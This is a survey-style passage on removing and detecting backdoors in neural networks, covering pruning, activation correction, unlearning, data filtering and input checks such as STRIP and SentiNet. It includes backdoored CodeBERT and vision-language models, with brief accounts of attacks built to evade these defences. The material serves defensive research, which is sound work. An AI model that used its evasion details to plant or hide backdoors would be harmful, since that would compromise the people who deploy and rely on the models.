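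On CIFAR-10, CLP took under three seconds on an ordinary processor and reduced clean accuracy by an average of 0.7 points. The ASR fell below 3% for six of seven attacks, including BadNets, Blended and WaNet, but only to 9.9% for the input-aware attack. One weakness is that the best value of $u$ varies between networks. Values of 3 to 4 worked for most of the networks that Zheng and colleagues tried, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9. CLP removes useful channels if $u$ is too low and leaves the backdoor in place if $u$ is too high. A defender without the trigger won't notice that the backdoor has survived.

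### Are backdoor neurons really separate?

Zheng and colleagues measured how much each channel's output changed when they added the trigger to an image. In some layers of a BadNets network, a few channels changed far more than the rest, and most of these also had unusually high Lipschitz bounds. But Dunnett and colleagues point out that most of the other channels changed too, and that the channels did not form two distinct clusters. Pruning can still work when the backdoor extends beyond the most affected channels, since it only has to weaken the trigger's effect enough for the network to predict the correct class.

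The separation also depends on the layer. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, Wu and Wang cut the ASR from 99.99% to 0.43% by removing two of the 48 convolutional neurons, and accuracy fell by 0.3 points. When they pruned only the later, fully connected layer, they removed 150 of its 512 neurons and lost nearly seven points of accuracy, but the ASR was still 4.4%. They suspect that networks recognise simple patterns, such as a small square, mainly in their early layers. If so, a method that prunes only one late layer, as Fine-Pruning does, may be pruning the wrong layer.

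In Dunnett and colleagues' benchmark of 288 combinations of attack, network, dataset and poisoning rate, none of the newer pruning methods had better median results than Fine-Pruning, though ANP and CLP were comparable. All three usually reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to a low level but sometimes failed badly. Results depended on the network's design as well as the trigger. CLP harmed clean accuracy much more on EfficientNet, and ANP left a higher ASR on MobileNet. Pruning methods held up better than retraining methods when clean images fell from 100 to 2 per class, although ANP's median ASR rose.

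### Pruning with the recovered trigger

A defender who has recovered a trigger can measure directly which neurons respond to it. Dunnett and colleagues describe how the pruning version of Neural Cleanse does this. The defender runs clean images through the network with and without the recovered trigger, compares each neuron's average activation in the final dense layer, and removes the neurons with the largest differences first. The defender can also keep testing the recovered trigger and stop pruning once it no longer works, which isn't possible with Fine-Pruning, ANP or CLP.

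Pruning guided by a recovered trigger removes the right neurons only if that trigger activates the same ones as the attacker's. Xu and colleagues found that the two triggers can produce quite different features inside the network, in which case pruning may disable the recovered trigger and leave the real backdoor working. Even when the defender knows the real trigger, a neuron that responds strongly to it may also be useful for clean images. In Dunnett and colleagues' benchmark, Neural Cleanse did clearly worse than Fine-Pruning on CIFAR-10, both in stopping attacks and in restoring correct labels.

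Neural Cleanse repairs a network only if its search finds a suspicious class. In *MergeGuard*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Jandali and Koushanfar (2025) applied it to two 18-layer networks, one with a WaNet backdoor and one whose trigger was a pattern of faint stripes over the whole image. The ASR stayed at 97.4% and 97.5%, and clean accuracy did not change either, so Neural Cleanse had evidently left both networks alone.

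### Correcting shifted activations

Li and colleagues use the recovered trigger without deleting any neurons. They observed that a trigger moves the activations of different images in a similar direction, so the shift between clean and triggered stop signs is fairly regular. If the defender reverses this shift, the network should recognise the triggered signs again.

Many networks already contain a step that can do this. Batch normalisation takes a neuron's raw value $z$, subtracts a stored mean $\mu$ and divides by a stored standard deviation $s$. Leaving out two further trained constants, the activation is

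$$a = \frac{z-\mu}{s}.$$

Suppose that a neuron's raw values for clean stop signs have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and that the network's stored mean and standard deviation match these. A clean stop sign with $z=5$ then gets the activation $(5-4)/2 = 0.5$. If the trigger moves the mean to 10 and narrows the standard deviation to 1, the same stop sign has $z=10.5$. Its activation becomes $(10.5-4)/2 = 3.25$, far outside the normal range. In the corrected copy of the network, the defender replaces the stored values with $\mu=10$ and $s=1$. The activation is then $(10.5-10)/1 = 0.5$, the same as without the trigger.

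The defender doesn't have the attacker's images, so Li and colleagues estimate the shift by pasting the recovered trigger onto clean images. Real activations seldom follow a normal distribution, so matching the mean and standard deviation may not be enough. Instead, the method sorts the activations into narrow intervals and adjusts the stored values until the shares of clean and triggered images in each interval are as similar as possible. For a simplified network with two classes and normally distributed inputs, Li and colleagues proved that the share of triggered images the network labels correctly rises steadily as the shift shrinks.

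The defender leaves the 11 million trained weights unchanged and sets fewer than 10,000 stored values. The method can also correct a neuron that serves both normal classification and the backdoor, so it doesn't require the backdoor to have neurons of its own. But the correction also shifts the activations of clean images, so the corrected copy handles only images assigned to the suspected target class.

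The table compares the correction with ANP on CIFAR-10, with 100 clean images per class.

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after ANP | ASR after correction | Recovery accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 95.7% | 4.7% | 1.4% | 88.4% |
| Single changed pixel | 89.1% | 12.3% | 1.0% | 88.6% |
| WaNet | 91.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 85.3% |
| Faint chessboard | 96.9% | 33.5% | 1.3% | 87.9% |
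| Blended | 97.3% | 51.2% | 12.8% | 62.5% |
| Stripes | 99.9% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 33.6% |

How much of the image a trigger changes is not enough to predict reliably whether pruning will succeed. ANP failed on the chessboard, Blended and stripe triggers, which all add a pattern to the whole image. Li and colleagues suggest that faint triggers of this kind affect most neurons moderately, so that removing a few neurons can't stop them. But ANP worked well on WaNet, which also changes the whole image.

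These results also conflict with those of Wu and Wang, who reported an ASR of about 0.5% for Blended and 0.3% for a stripe trigger after ANP. Li and colleagues attribute such gaps to their smaller clean sets, but that can't explain this one, because their clean set was larger (1,000 images, compared with Wu and Wang's 500). The triggers differed (a Hello Kitty picture in one Blended attack, random noise in the other), and the settings may have differed too. A defender should be wary of relying on a single published figure for either trigger.

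The correction also has trouble with some global triggers. It nearly stopped the stripe attack but restored the correct labels for only a third of the striped images. The recovered trigger doesn't always have to be the same type as the real one. Li and colleagues searched for patches and added patterns, not warps, yet the correction still worked on WaNet, a warping attack, presumably because the substitute trigger shifted the activations in a similar way.

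The correction can work with ten clean images per class. With that much data on a face recognition network, it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 97.7% to 0.5% and restored the correct label for 88.9% of triggered images. It also reduced the ASR from 99.8% to 0.7% for an attack trained to keep the activations of triggered images close to those of clean ones.

### Capping activations

MM-BD, which detects backdoors from unusually large margins between classes, has a mitigation step that does not require knowing the trigger or the target class. Its developers observed that triggered images produce abnormally large activations. As Dunnett and colleagues explain, the defender therefore learns an upper limit for each channel and reduces any activation above it to that limit. For example, if clean images never push a channel beyond 3 and the trigger pushes it to 12, a limit of 3 removes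 most of the trigger's effect and leaves clean images unchanged. The defender sets the limits as low as possible while keeping the network's outputs on a small set of clean images close to what they were before.

Capping can work even when the trigger and clean images activate the same neurons, as long as the trigger activates them more strongly. It should work best on strong triggers that cause extreme values in a few channels, and less well on faint ones that raise many channels slightly within their normal range. Liu and colleagues note that a backdoor could instead suppress neurons that clean images activate, which an upper limit would not prevent. In Dunnett and colleagues' benchmark, capping often left a high ASR and failed to restore correct labels. They also criticise the method for penalising high limits equally in every layer, although normal activation sizes differ between layers.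 MM-BD's strong detection results are therefore no reason to rely on its repair.

### Transformers

Mitigations developed for convolutional networks can fail on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them with layers that include large blocks of fully connected neurons. MergeGuard removes whole layers by merging pairs of them, without trying to find the backdoor neurons in these blocks.

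Two fully connected layers normally have a nonlinear step between them. MergeGuard uses one that leaves positive values alone and multiplies negative values by a slope $s$. When $s=1$, the step does nothing, and the two layers are equivalent to a single one:

$$W_2(W_1x+b_1)+b_2 = (W_2W_1)x + (W_2b_1+b_2).$$

The defender fine-tunes the network on clean images with an added penalty of $(1-s)^2$, which pushes the slope $s$ towards 1, and then merges the layers. Merging doesn't change any output once the slope is 1, so the backdoor must disappear during fine-tuning, as the nonlinear step becomes linear. MergeGuard is therefore as much a retraining method as a pruning method. It also made the transformers up to 15% smaller.

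The table gives Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues' results on a vision transformer. TrojanNN is an attack that uses a trigger designed to strongly activate particular neurons.

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after Fine-Pruning | ASR after MergeGuard | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after MergeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 93.4% | 65.5% | 11.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% |
| TrojanNN | 100% | 100% | 7.4% | 98.0% | 92.7% |
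| WaNet | 84.7% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 94.5% | 94.1% |
| Blended | 99.96% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 98.2% | 92.7% |
| Stripes | 89.4% | 87.9% | 2.0% | 86.8% | 92.9% |

Fine-Pruning worked properly only on WaNet. It also stopped the Blended attack, but clean accuracy fell to 31.6%, which made the network useless. MergeGuard reduced the ASR for all five triggers without using any information about them. Its average loss of clean accuracy was only 1.5 points because accuracy rose on the stripe network. Accuracy fell by more than five points on the Blended and TrojanNN networks.

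Knowing the trigger still helped when the search method suited it. On the transformer, Neural Cleanse reduced the ASR to below 1% for BadNets, TrojanNN and WaNet, with clean accuracy of about 97%, but the ASR remained at 47% for Blended and 81% for stripes. This version of Neural Cleanse probably also retrained the network, because accuracy on the stripe network rose by more than nine points, which pruning alone would be unlikely to achieve.

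## When does retraining remove a backdoor?

Training changes a network's weights to correct its mistakes, and a backdoored network makes few mistakes on clean images. Suppose it gives the class "stop" a probability of 99% for a clean stop sign. With the usual training loss, the pressure to raise the score for "stop" is proportional to one minus that probability, or 0.01. If the network gives "stop" only 1% when the trigger is on the sign, the pressure is 99 times as strong. A defender who has the trigger can cause such mistakes by adding it to images. Most methods for a defender without the trigger cause mistakes in some other way.

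### Unlearning a recovered trigger

To unlearn a trigger, the defender pastes it onto clean images, keeps their correct labels, and fine-tunes the network on altered and unaltered images together. If $\hat B$ inserts the recovered trigger and $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, the defender solves

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\lambda L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+(1-\lambda)L\big(f_\theta(\hat B(x_i)),y_i\big)\Big].$$

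The first term preserves accuracy on clean images, and the second trains the network to ignore the trigger. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms.

Retraining can remove a backdoor with little data. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024) reports that for CodeBERT, a language model for program code, inserting the recovered trigger into about 218 clean samples (20% of them) was enough to eliminate the backdoor. Inserting it into too many samples lowered accuracy on normal code. The method in *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (2024) retrains only the batch normalisation layers, which hold a small fraction of a network's values.

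Retraining teaches the network to ignore the recovered trigger, and it will ignore the attacker's trigger too only if both affect it in much the same way. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (Gu, Javidi and colleagues, 2024) applied Neural Cleanse to CIFAR-10 networks, using 5% of the training images. The ASR of a BadNets patch fell from 95.1% to 1.0%. For Gotham, an Instagram filter that blurs the picture and turns it grey, the ASR was still 70.5% on average, compared with 24.5% after fine-tuning on clean images alone. For TrojanNN, it averaged 41% over ten runs with a standard deviation of 48 points, so nearly every run must have ended close to 0% or 100%. The search presumably found a good substitute for the trigger in some runs and not in others.

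*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar failure on Blended, where Neural Cleanse left the ASR at 84.3%, slightly worse than the 82.2% after plain fine-tuning. On four other attacks, including WaNet, Neural Cleanse changed neither the ASR nor the clean accuracy, evidently because its search found no suspicious class and the repair never started. Neural Cleanse also flagged no class for the clean-label attack in *Narcissus* (2022), which spreads its pattern over the whole image.

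A repair can also stop the attack but reduce clean accuracy too much. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) reports that on Tiny ImageNet, Neural Cleanse lowered the average ASR of six attacks from 96.9% to 0.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 45.3% to 20.1%. On the BadNets network, clean accuracy fell to 5.1%. The low ASR is therefore weak evidence that the recovered triggers were accurate, since a network that misclassifies nearly everything will rarely output the attacker's target.

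A defender can allow for an inaccurate estimate of the trigger by unlearning many possible triggers at once. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a method that models a distribution of triggers. Dunnett and colleagues call this method MESA and note that the defender has to know the trigger's position, its approximate size and the target class. A related method, BAERASER, trains the network away from the target class instead of towards the correct one. The loss for avoiding the target class has no lower bound, so it can soon outweigh the rest of the training loss.

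### Fine-tuning without a trigger

Zhu, Wei and colleagues examined why plain fine-tuning on clean images, the last step of Fine-Pruning, often fails on its own. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network with a Blended backdoor for 100 epochs on 2,500 clean images, at the original learning rate. The attack success rate fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. Fine-tuning hardly changed the weights in the last convolutional layer, and it corrected the neurons that responded most to the trigger no more strongly than the others.

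The table gives their results for plain fine-tuning and three methods that build on it, all using the same amount of clean data. The LF attack adds a faint, smooth pattern to the whole image.

| Trigger | ASR before | Plain fine-tuning | FT-SAM | NAD | i-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 93.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| WaNet | 98.9% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| TrojanNN | 100% | 35.5% | 4.1% | 5.8% | 0.5% |
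| Input-aware | 98.4% | 65.9% | 1.1% | 10.4% | 8.9% |
| Blended | 97.7% | 82.2% | 4.9% | 55.0% | 6.0% |
| LF | 99.1% | 93.9% | 3.8% | 75.5% | 12.0% |
| *Mean clean accuracy, ten attacks* | 91.2% | 91.8% | 92.1% | 91.5% | 88.2% |

Trigger size doesn't explain when plain fine-tuning works. Fine-tuning removed the WaNet backdoor, although a warp changes the whole image, and it cut the ASR of a stripe pattern from 97.9% to 5.7%. The stripe network came from a clean-label attack that had left its clean accuracy at only 84.5%, which fine-tuning raised to 90.5%. A second clean-label attack gave nearly the same results. Both clean-label networks were still making many mistakes on clean images before fine-tuning, and correcting these probably weakened the backdoor too.

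More forceful fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place or badly damage the model's performance on clean inputs. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested it on models that answer questions about images or describe them. On LLaVA, five of six attacks still succeeded more than 83% of the time. On Qwen3-VL, fine-tuning cut the success rate of a Blended attack to 0.2%, but the model's score on clean questions fell from 83.6 to 8.7.

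### Disturbing the weights

FT-SAM, the method that Zhu, Wei and colleagues propose, makes the network err by disturbing its weights. At each step it looks for the small change $\epsilon$ to the weights that most increases the loss on clean images. It then works out the correction that the disturbed network needs and applies it to the original weights:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\lVert T_w^{-1}\epsilon\rVert_2\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon).$$

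$T_w$ is a diagonal matrix of the absolute values of the weights, so a large weight can change more than a small one. To a first approximation, weight $w_i$ changes in proportion to $w_i^2 g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss for that weight. If two weights have equal gradients and one is four times as large as the other, the larger one changes sixteen times as much.

The method favours large weights because neurons that responded strongly to the trigger also tended to have large weights. It therefore relies on an assumption about where the backdoor sits in the network, but not about what the trigger looks like. On the small convolutional network in the table, the ASR ended below 5% for all ten attacks. But when Gu, Javidi and colleagues tested FT-SAM on a vision transformer, the ASR of TrojanNN was still 100% afterwards. Dunnett and colleagues add that the limit $\rho$ applies to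 each step separately, so the weights can drift far over many steps. They also say that a small clean set may give a poor estimate of the disturbance.

### Distilling a cleaner copy

Neural attention distillation (NAD) uses two copies of the network. The defender fine-tunes one copy, the teacher, on clean images. The other copy, the student, then trains on the same images with an extra penalty for responding to different parts of the image than the teacher does. To measure this, NAD adds up the activations $a_i$ of all channels in a layer at each position in the image:

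$$A(x)=\sum_{i}|a_i(x)|^p,\qquad p>1.$$

The resulting attention map has high values where the layer responds strongly. The penalty is the distance between the two copies' maps after scaling them to the same overall magnitude. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) reports that this step draws the network's attention away from the trigger far more effectively than standard fine-tuning does.

NAD uses a map of positions, so it should work better against a sticker than against a colour filter, which has no position. On the Gotham filter, NAD reduced the ASR to 4.1%, but the network's clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 29.5%. NAD also assumes that fine-tuning has already weakened the backdoor in the teacher. Dunnett and colleagues doubt that NAD can help when fine-tuning hasn't done so, and the results for Blended and LF support them. The input-aware attack is a partial exception, because fine-tuning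 alone left its ASR at 65.9% and NAD brought it down to 10.4%.

A defender without labelled images can use a variant called BCU, in which the suspect network is the teacher rather than the student. The student is a copy of it with some weights reset to random values, more of them in the later layers. The resets damage both the normal task and the backdoor. The student then learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities on clean images, so it relearns only the normal task. These images can come from a different dataset.

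### Searching for harmful changes to the image

Adversarial unlearning merges the search for a trigger and the repair into one process. In *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) set out the problem that their method, i-BAU, tries to solve:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le C}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

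The inner step of i-BAU searches for a single pattern $\delta$, no larger than $C$, that causes the most errors when added to every clean image. The outer step trains the network to classify the images correctly even with $\delta$ added. The search only has to push images away from their correct class, so the defender doesn't need to know the target class or whether there are several. Unlearning a recovered trigger is a special case in which the defender finishes searching before repairing the network. i-BAU keeps searching as the network changes, so it can find a second harmful pattern after it has trained against the first.

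Simply alternating the two steps worked badly. Over 20 runs, the ASR fell slowly and erratically, and the results differed widely from run to run. One reason is that the most harmful pattern itself changes when the weights change. Writing $H(\delta,\theta)$ for the average loss above, the full gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta H(\delta,\theta)+\Big(\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta H(\delta,\theta).$$

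Ordinary adversarial training uses only the first part. That would be justified for a well-behaved loss if every search found the worst possible pattern, but in practice the searches don't. i-BAU also estimates the second part. Zeng and colleagues found that it still worked with only 100 clean images, while none of the six defences they compared it with gave acceptable results.

i-BAU assumes that the trigger is a single pattern of limited size, added to every image. Blended comes close to this, and i-BAU reduced its ASR to 6.0%. A colour filter changes each pixel by a different amount and often by a lot. On the Gotham filter, i-BAU left an average ASR of 39.1%, worse than plain fine-tuning. Yet it also worked fairly well on the input-aware attack, whose trigger differs from image to image, so a trigger that breaks the assumption can still be within its reach.

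The published results for i-BAU on TrojanNN conflict. Zhu, Wei and colleagues measured an ASR of 0.5% after the repair, while Gu, Javidi and colleagues measured 82.2% with the same network type, dataset and share of clean images. The second team had trained its networks for 350 passes through the data, long after they stopped making errors on the training set. The long training may have made the backdoor harder for i-BAU to remove, although plain fine-tuning removed it more easily from those networks, leaving an ASR of 3.1%, compared with 35.5% in the first team's networks.

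Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) drops the assumption of one pattern for all images and searches for a separate change $\delta$ to each. Any network has such weak points, so the method has to pick out those that come from the backdoor. It keeps a frozen copy $f_{\bar\theta}$ of the original network and looks for changes that fool both copies in the same way:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\;\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)+L\big(f_{\bar\theta}(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),f_{\bar\theta}(x+\delta)\big).$$

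JS divergence measures how much the two copies' predicted probabilities differ. If a change to an image makes both copies classify a stop sign as "speed limit", it probably exploits something the repair has not yet removed. The defender then trains the current network to give that shared wrong class a low probability while keeping its accuracy on clean images.

Changes found in this way can substitute for the trigger because small harmful changes tend to make the model assign images to the backdoor's target class. Dunnett and colleagues describe an earlier method, PBE, based on the same observation, though in the experiment behind it, the model assigned at most 61% of the altered images to the target class.

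On the BadNets network for Tiny ImageNet, SAU cut the ASR from nearly 100% to 0%, while i-BAU left it at 99.9%. SAU also reduced clean accuracy from 45.4% to 40.0%. Only 6.3% of triggered images received their correct label, so the trigger no longer produced the attacker's target label but still disrupted classification. SAU's training step may be responsible, since it penalizes the wrong class without directly rewarding the correct one.

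### Forgetting and relearning

Selective amnesia (SEAM), from the TrojAI programme, makes the network err by training it on wrong labels. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Amnesia*, describe two steps:

1. Forget: give a few clean images random wrong labels, with new ones on each pass, and train until accuracy on these images is close to guessing.
2. Relearn: train on other clean images with correct labels until accuracy reaches 97% of its original value.

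To explain why this should work, they approximate the network by a model that is linear in its weights. Suppose that the defender trains on images $X_F$ with labels $y_F$. The resulting change in the network's outputs on any other images $X$ is then

$$\Delta(X)=\big\lVert M(X)\,\big(y_F-f(X_F)\big)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $M(X)$ depends on the images but not on the labels. With correct labels, the difference $y_F-f(X_F)$ is nearly zero, which is the weakness of plain fine-tuning again. Zhu, Tang and colleagues prove that random wrong labels make the change as large as possible for a given set of images. This holds for triggered images too, so the defender can make the network forget the backdoor without having the trigger. During relearning, the outputs change most on images that resemble the clean ones. Triggered images resemble them less in the network's internal features, so the backdoor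 should not come back with the normal task.

In tests on four CIFAR-10 networks with two kinds of backdoor, SEAM used 50 images for forgetting and 5,000 for relearning. The ASR fell from about 100% to between 1.2% and 3.7%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.8 points. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on 5,000 images reached only 71.8% accuracy, compared with 91.4% with SEAM. Forgetting mostly changes the later layers, so the network keeps much of what its early layers learned from the full dataset. Traces of the backdoor may also remain in those early layers, and later training on poisoned data could revive it.

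Zhu, Tang and colleagues score each repair with a formula that they also call Fidelity but that differs from TrojAI's:

$$\frac{\text{clean accuracy}_{\text{after}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{clean accuracy}_{\text{before}}}.$$

The two formulas give nearly the same score when a repair succeeds. When the backdoor survives, TrojAI's score is close to zero and the other can be negative. SEAM scored 96%, 89% and 85% with clean images equal to 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, while NAD scored 81%, 56% and 19%. On models from five TrojAI rounds, with 0.1% of the data, SEAM averaged 88–93% per round, compared with 63–73% for Fine-Pruning and 53–67% for Neural Cleanse. SEAM took less than a minute per model, while the other two took over half an hour. It also lowered the accuracy of four clean CIFAR-10 networks by only about one point on average, which matters to a defender who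 skips detection and so may repair clean models too.

SEAM did less well when the network's internal representations of triggered images resembled those of clean ones. It left an ASR of about 22% after an attack designed to produce that resemblance, and 7–9% after a clean-label attack. Zhu, Tang and colleagues also used trigger inversion to find natural trojans in networks that nobody had attacked. For these, SEAM lowered the ASR from 72–85% to 43–60%. Relearning on images from the original training set may teach the network the same shortcut again. When they used images from outside that set, the ASR fell further, to 29–34%.

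The images used for relearning also have to be clean. With a single triggered image among 5,000, the average score fell from 98.2% to 95.2%, and with 50 it fell to 65%. An attacker could avoid SEAM by putting the backdoor in a separate part of the network, but this requires full control over training and produces an unusual architecture that a defender may notice.

Zhu, Tang and colleagues suggest that information about the trigger's pattern could make the forgetting step more precise, so that the network loses less of its normal ability and relearns it faster.

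### Replacing the last layer

ETF-FT, also from TrojAI, makes the network err by replacing its last layer. When training continues long after a network has stopped making errors on its training data, the last layer's rows of weights, one per class, approach a very regular arrangement, a phenomenon known as neural collapse. All rows have the same length, and with $K$ classes the cosine of the angle between any two of them is

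$$-\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

For three classes, the rows point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120° apart. For ten classes, the angle is about 96°. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame (ETF).

A backdoor disturbs this symmetry. Gu, Javidi and colleagues found that the target's row was consistently shorter than the others, and that the differences in length grew with the share of poisoned images. (A short row can still have the unusually large sum that the San Diego detector is designed to detect, if few of its weights are negative.) ETF-FT replaces the last layer with a randomly oriented ETF, freezes it, and fine-tunes all the other layers on clean images. The new rows are unrelated to the old features, so the network at first misclassifies most clean images and the other layers must change a lot.

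The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after repair with ETF-FT and with other methods from the same tests, using 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images.

| Method | ResNet, TrojanNN | ResNet, Gotham filter | Transformer, BadNets | Transformer, TrojanNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99.9% | 100% | 87.1% | 100% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 3.1% | 24.5% | 20.5% | 100% |
| FT-SAM | 8.1% | 10.6% | 1.9% | 100% |
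| NAD | 1.5% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 100% |
| i-BAU | 82.2% | 39.1% | 10.9% | 9.7% |
| Neural Cleanse | 41.1% | 70.5% | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| ETF-FT | 0.04% | 14.9% | 1.2% | 10.8% |

On the transformer with TrojanNN, ETF-FT reduced clean accuracy by only 1.3 points. i-BAU reached a similar attack success rate but left the network with 36% accuracy. Neural Cleanse did best on this test, which suggests that it found a good substitute for the trigger. The transformer results come from single runs, and Gu, Javidi and colleagues tuned each method only lightly for this architecture. ETF-FT was weaker on the Gotham filter, where it also reduced accuracy by more than eight points.

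ETF-FT reduced the ASR from 90.7% to 2.6% even when the attacker had fixed the last layer to an ETF from the start, leaving no asymmetry to correct. Restoring symmetry therefore can't be the only reason the method works. Giving the other layers a new set of rows to match may matter at least as much. FST, a method that Dunnett and colleagues describe, supports this explanation. It resets the last layer to random values and penalises any return to the old ones, without requiring symmetry.

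### Removing poisoned data and training again

A defender who holds the training data can try to remove the poisoned images and train a new network. Two common filters look at the features that a network trained on the suspect data assigns to the images of each class. Activation clustering divides each class into two groups and treats one as suspicious if it is small or clearly separate. The spectral signature method finds the direction $v$ along which the features $h_i$ of a class vary most, and scores each image by

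$$s_i=\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $\bar h$ is the average for the class. The defender discards the images with the highest scores.

Suppose 900 images labelled "speed limit" show real speed limit signs and lie near 0 along this direction, while another 100 with that label show stop signs with a yellow square and lie near 10. The average is 1, so the score, which is the squared distance from the average, is about 1 for the real speed limit signs and about 81 for the poisoned images. Abbasi and colleagues consider such filters effective against many attacks that use patches or false labels.

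Correctly labelled poisoned images really are speed limit signs. They have the same features as the rest of their class and differ only by the trigger, which may change the features less than the weather or the camera angle does. In Zhu, Wei and colleagues' tests, activation clustering followed by retraining left an ASR of 99.1% and 98.2% for two clean-label attacks. It didn't reliably work against attacks with false labels either. The ASR was still 95.1% for Blended. For BadNets it fell to 16.6%, but clean accuracy dropped from 91.8% to 48.8%, probably because the filter had discarded many clean images.

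How quickly a network learns each image can reveal poisoned images that its features do not. A method called ABL picks out the images whose loss falls fastest early in training, then trains the network to unlearn them. This works because a fixed trigger is easier to learn than a natural class. In the same tests, ABL reduced the ASR to 0% for both clean-label attacks and to below 1% for five others. It failed on WaNet, on the input-aware attack and on a version of BadNets in which every class had its own target. WaNet and the input-aware attack normally require control over training, so a defender who trains the network is less likely to face them. However, mean accuracy over all ten attacks fell sharply, from 91.2% before the repair to 65.5% after it.

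Poisoned images that the defender has found are also useful for retraining, because they contain the attacker's real trigger. If a stop sign with a yellow square is falsely labeled "speed limit", correcting the label makes it an ideal image for unlearning the backdoor. Clean-label poison is already labeled correctly, so the defender would first have to extract the trigger and paste it onto images of other classes.

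## When is it better to filter or clean inputs?

Pruning and retraining require the model's weights, which a customer of an online classification service doesn't have. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes defences that work on inputs as especially useful when retraining or inspecting the model is impractical.

A defender who has the model's weights may still prefer filtering or cleaning inputs to repairing the model. With only ten clean images per class, a repair can stop the attack but ruin the model, as ANP did in Li and colleagues' tests. A repair also takes time to prepare and check, and the service may have to keep running in the meantime. *TED++* (2025) compares input detection to a firewall in front of a deployed model.

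The defender can reject suspicious inputs, or clean every input and let the model classify the result. Rejection suits a door lock with face recognition, which can alert a guard when it rejects an image. Cleaning is better for a self-driving car approaching a stop sign, because the car has to act on its camera image even if the image is suspicious.

### Rejecting inputs that carry a trigger

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) detects triggers by mixing each incoming image with other images. A picture of an 8 mixed with a picture of a 5 is hard to read, so a normal network's predictions become uncertain. If the 8 carries a strong trigger, the trigger usually survives the mixing, and a backdoored network predicts the target class with high confidence every time.

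STRIP blends the input with $N$ randomly chosen clean images and averages the entropy of the predictions:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} p_{n,i}\log_2 p_{n,i},$$

where $p_{n,i}$ is the probability that the network gives class $i$ for blend $n$. Entropy is zero when the network is certain and, with ten classes, about 3.3 when it considers them all equally likely.

Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a network that reads any digit with a small square in the corner as a 7. They blend an 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. Suppose that for the clean 8 the network divides its probability between two digits, 50/50 for the first blend, then 90/10, 80/20 and 99/1. For the 8 with the square, it gives 99% to "7" each time. The entropies are then (the probabilities are invented):

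| Blended with | 5 | 3 | 0 | 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 8 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| 8 with the square | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The defender rejects inputs with low average entropy and can set the threshold from clean images alone. On one CIFAR-10 network, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so a threshold of 0.28 rejected about 1% of them. At that rejection rate, STRIP caught every triggered image in four of five tests and missed 1.85% in the fifth, which used a square trigger on handwritten digits. Most of the triggered images it missed no longer activated the backdoor.

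Trigger size has little effect on STRIP, which also caught a faint Hello Kitty picture spread over the whole image. But STRIP relies on the trigger working on almost any image. When Gao and colleagues built a backdoor that worked on only seven of ten source classes, clean and triggered images still had different entropies, but a defender without triggered examples could not have set a reliable threshold. STRIP is also less reliable against triggers made for a single image, because blending changes the image that the trigger has to match.

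An attacker can also train a model to evade STRIP by blending triggered images with others and giving the blends random labels. In a test of this attack, the backdoor still worked on 99.95% of triggered images, and their entropies resembled those of clean images. But the clean images had entropies above 3, far higher than normal, so a defender who checked them would notice something was wrong with the model.

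*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) searches an image for a small region that controls the prediction. It uses Grad-CAM, which calculates from the network's gradients which parts of the image most support the predicted class. SentiNet cuts out the most influential region, pastes it onto clean images, and counts how many the network then assigns to the same class. A large region can change predictions just by covering the object, so SentiNet also pastes random noise of the same shape. If the region changes most predictions but the noise leaves the network confident, the region probably contains a trigger.

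SentiNet caught 365 of 368 successful attacks on a face recognition network and wrongly flagged one of 400 clean images. It did worse on a traffic-sign network whose trigger was a yellow flower, catching 114 of 134 attacks and flagging 19 of 145 clean stop signs. Chou and colleagues attribute this to a coarse heatmap, which probably included parts of the sign around the flower.

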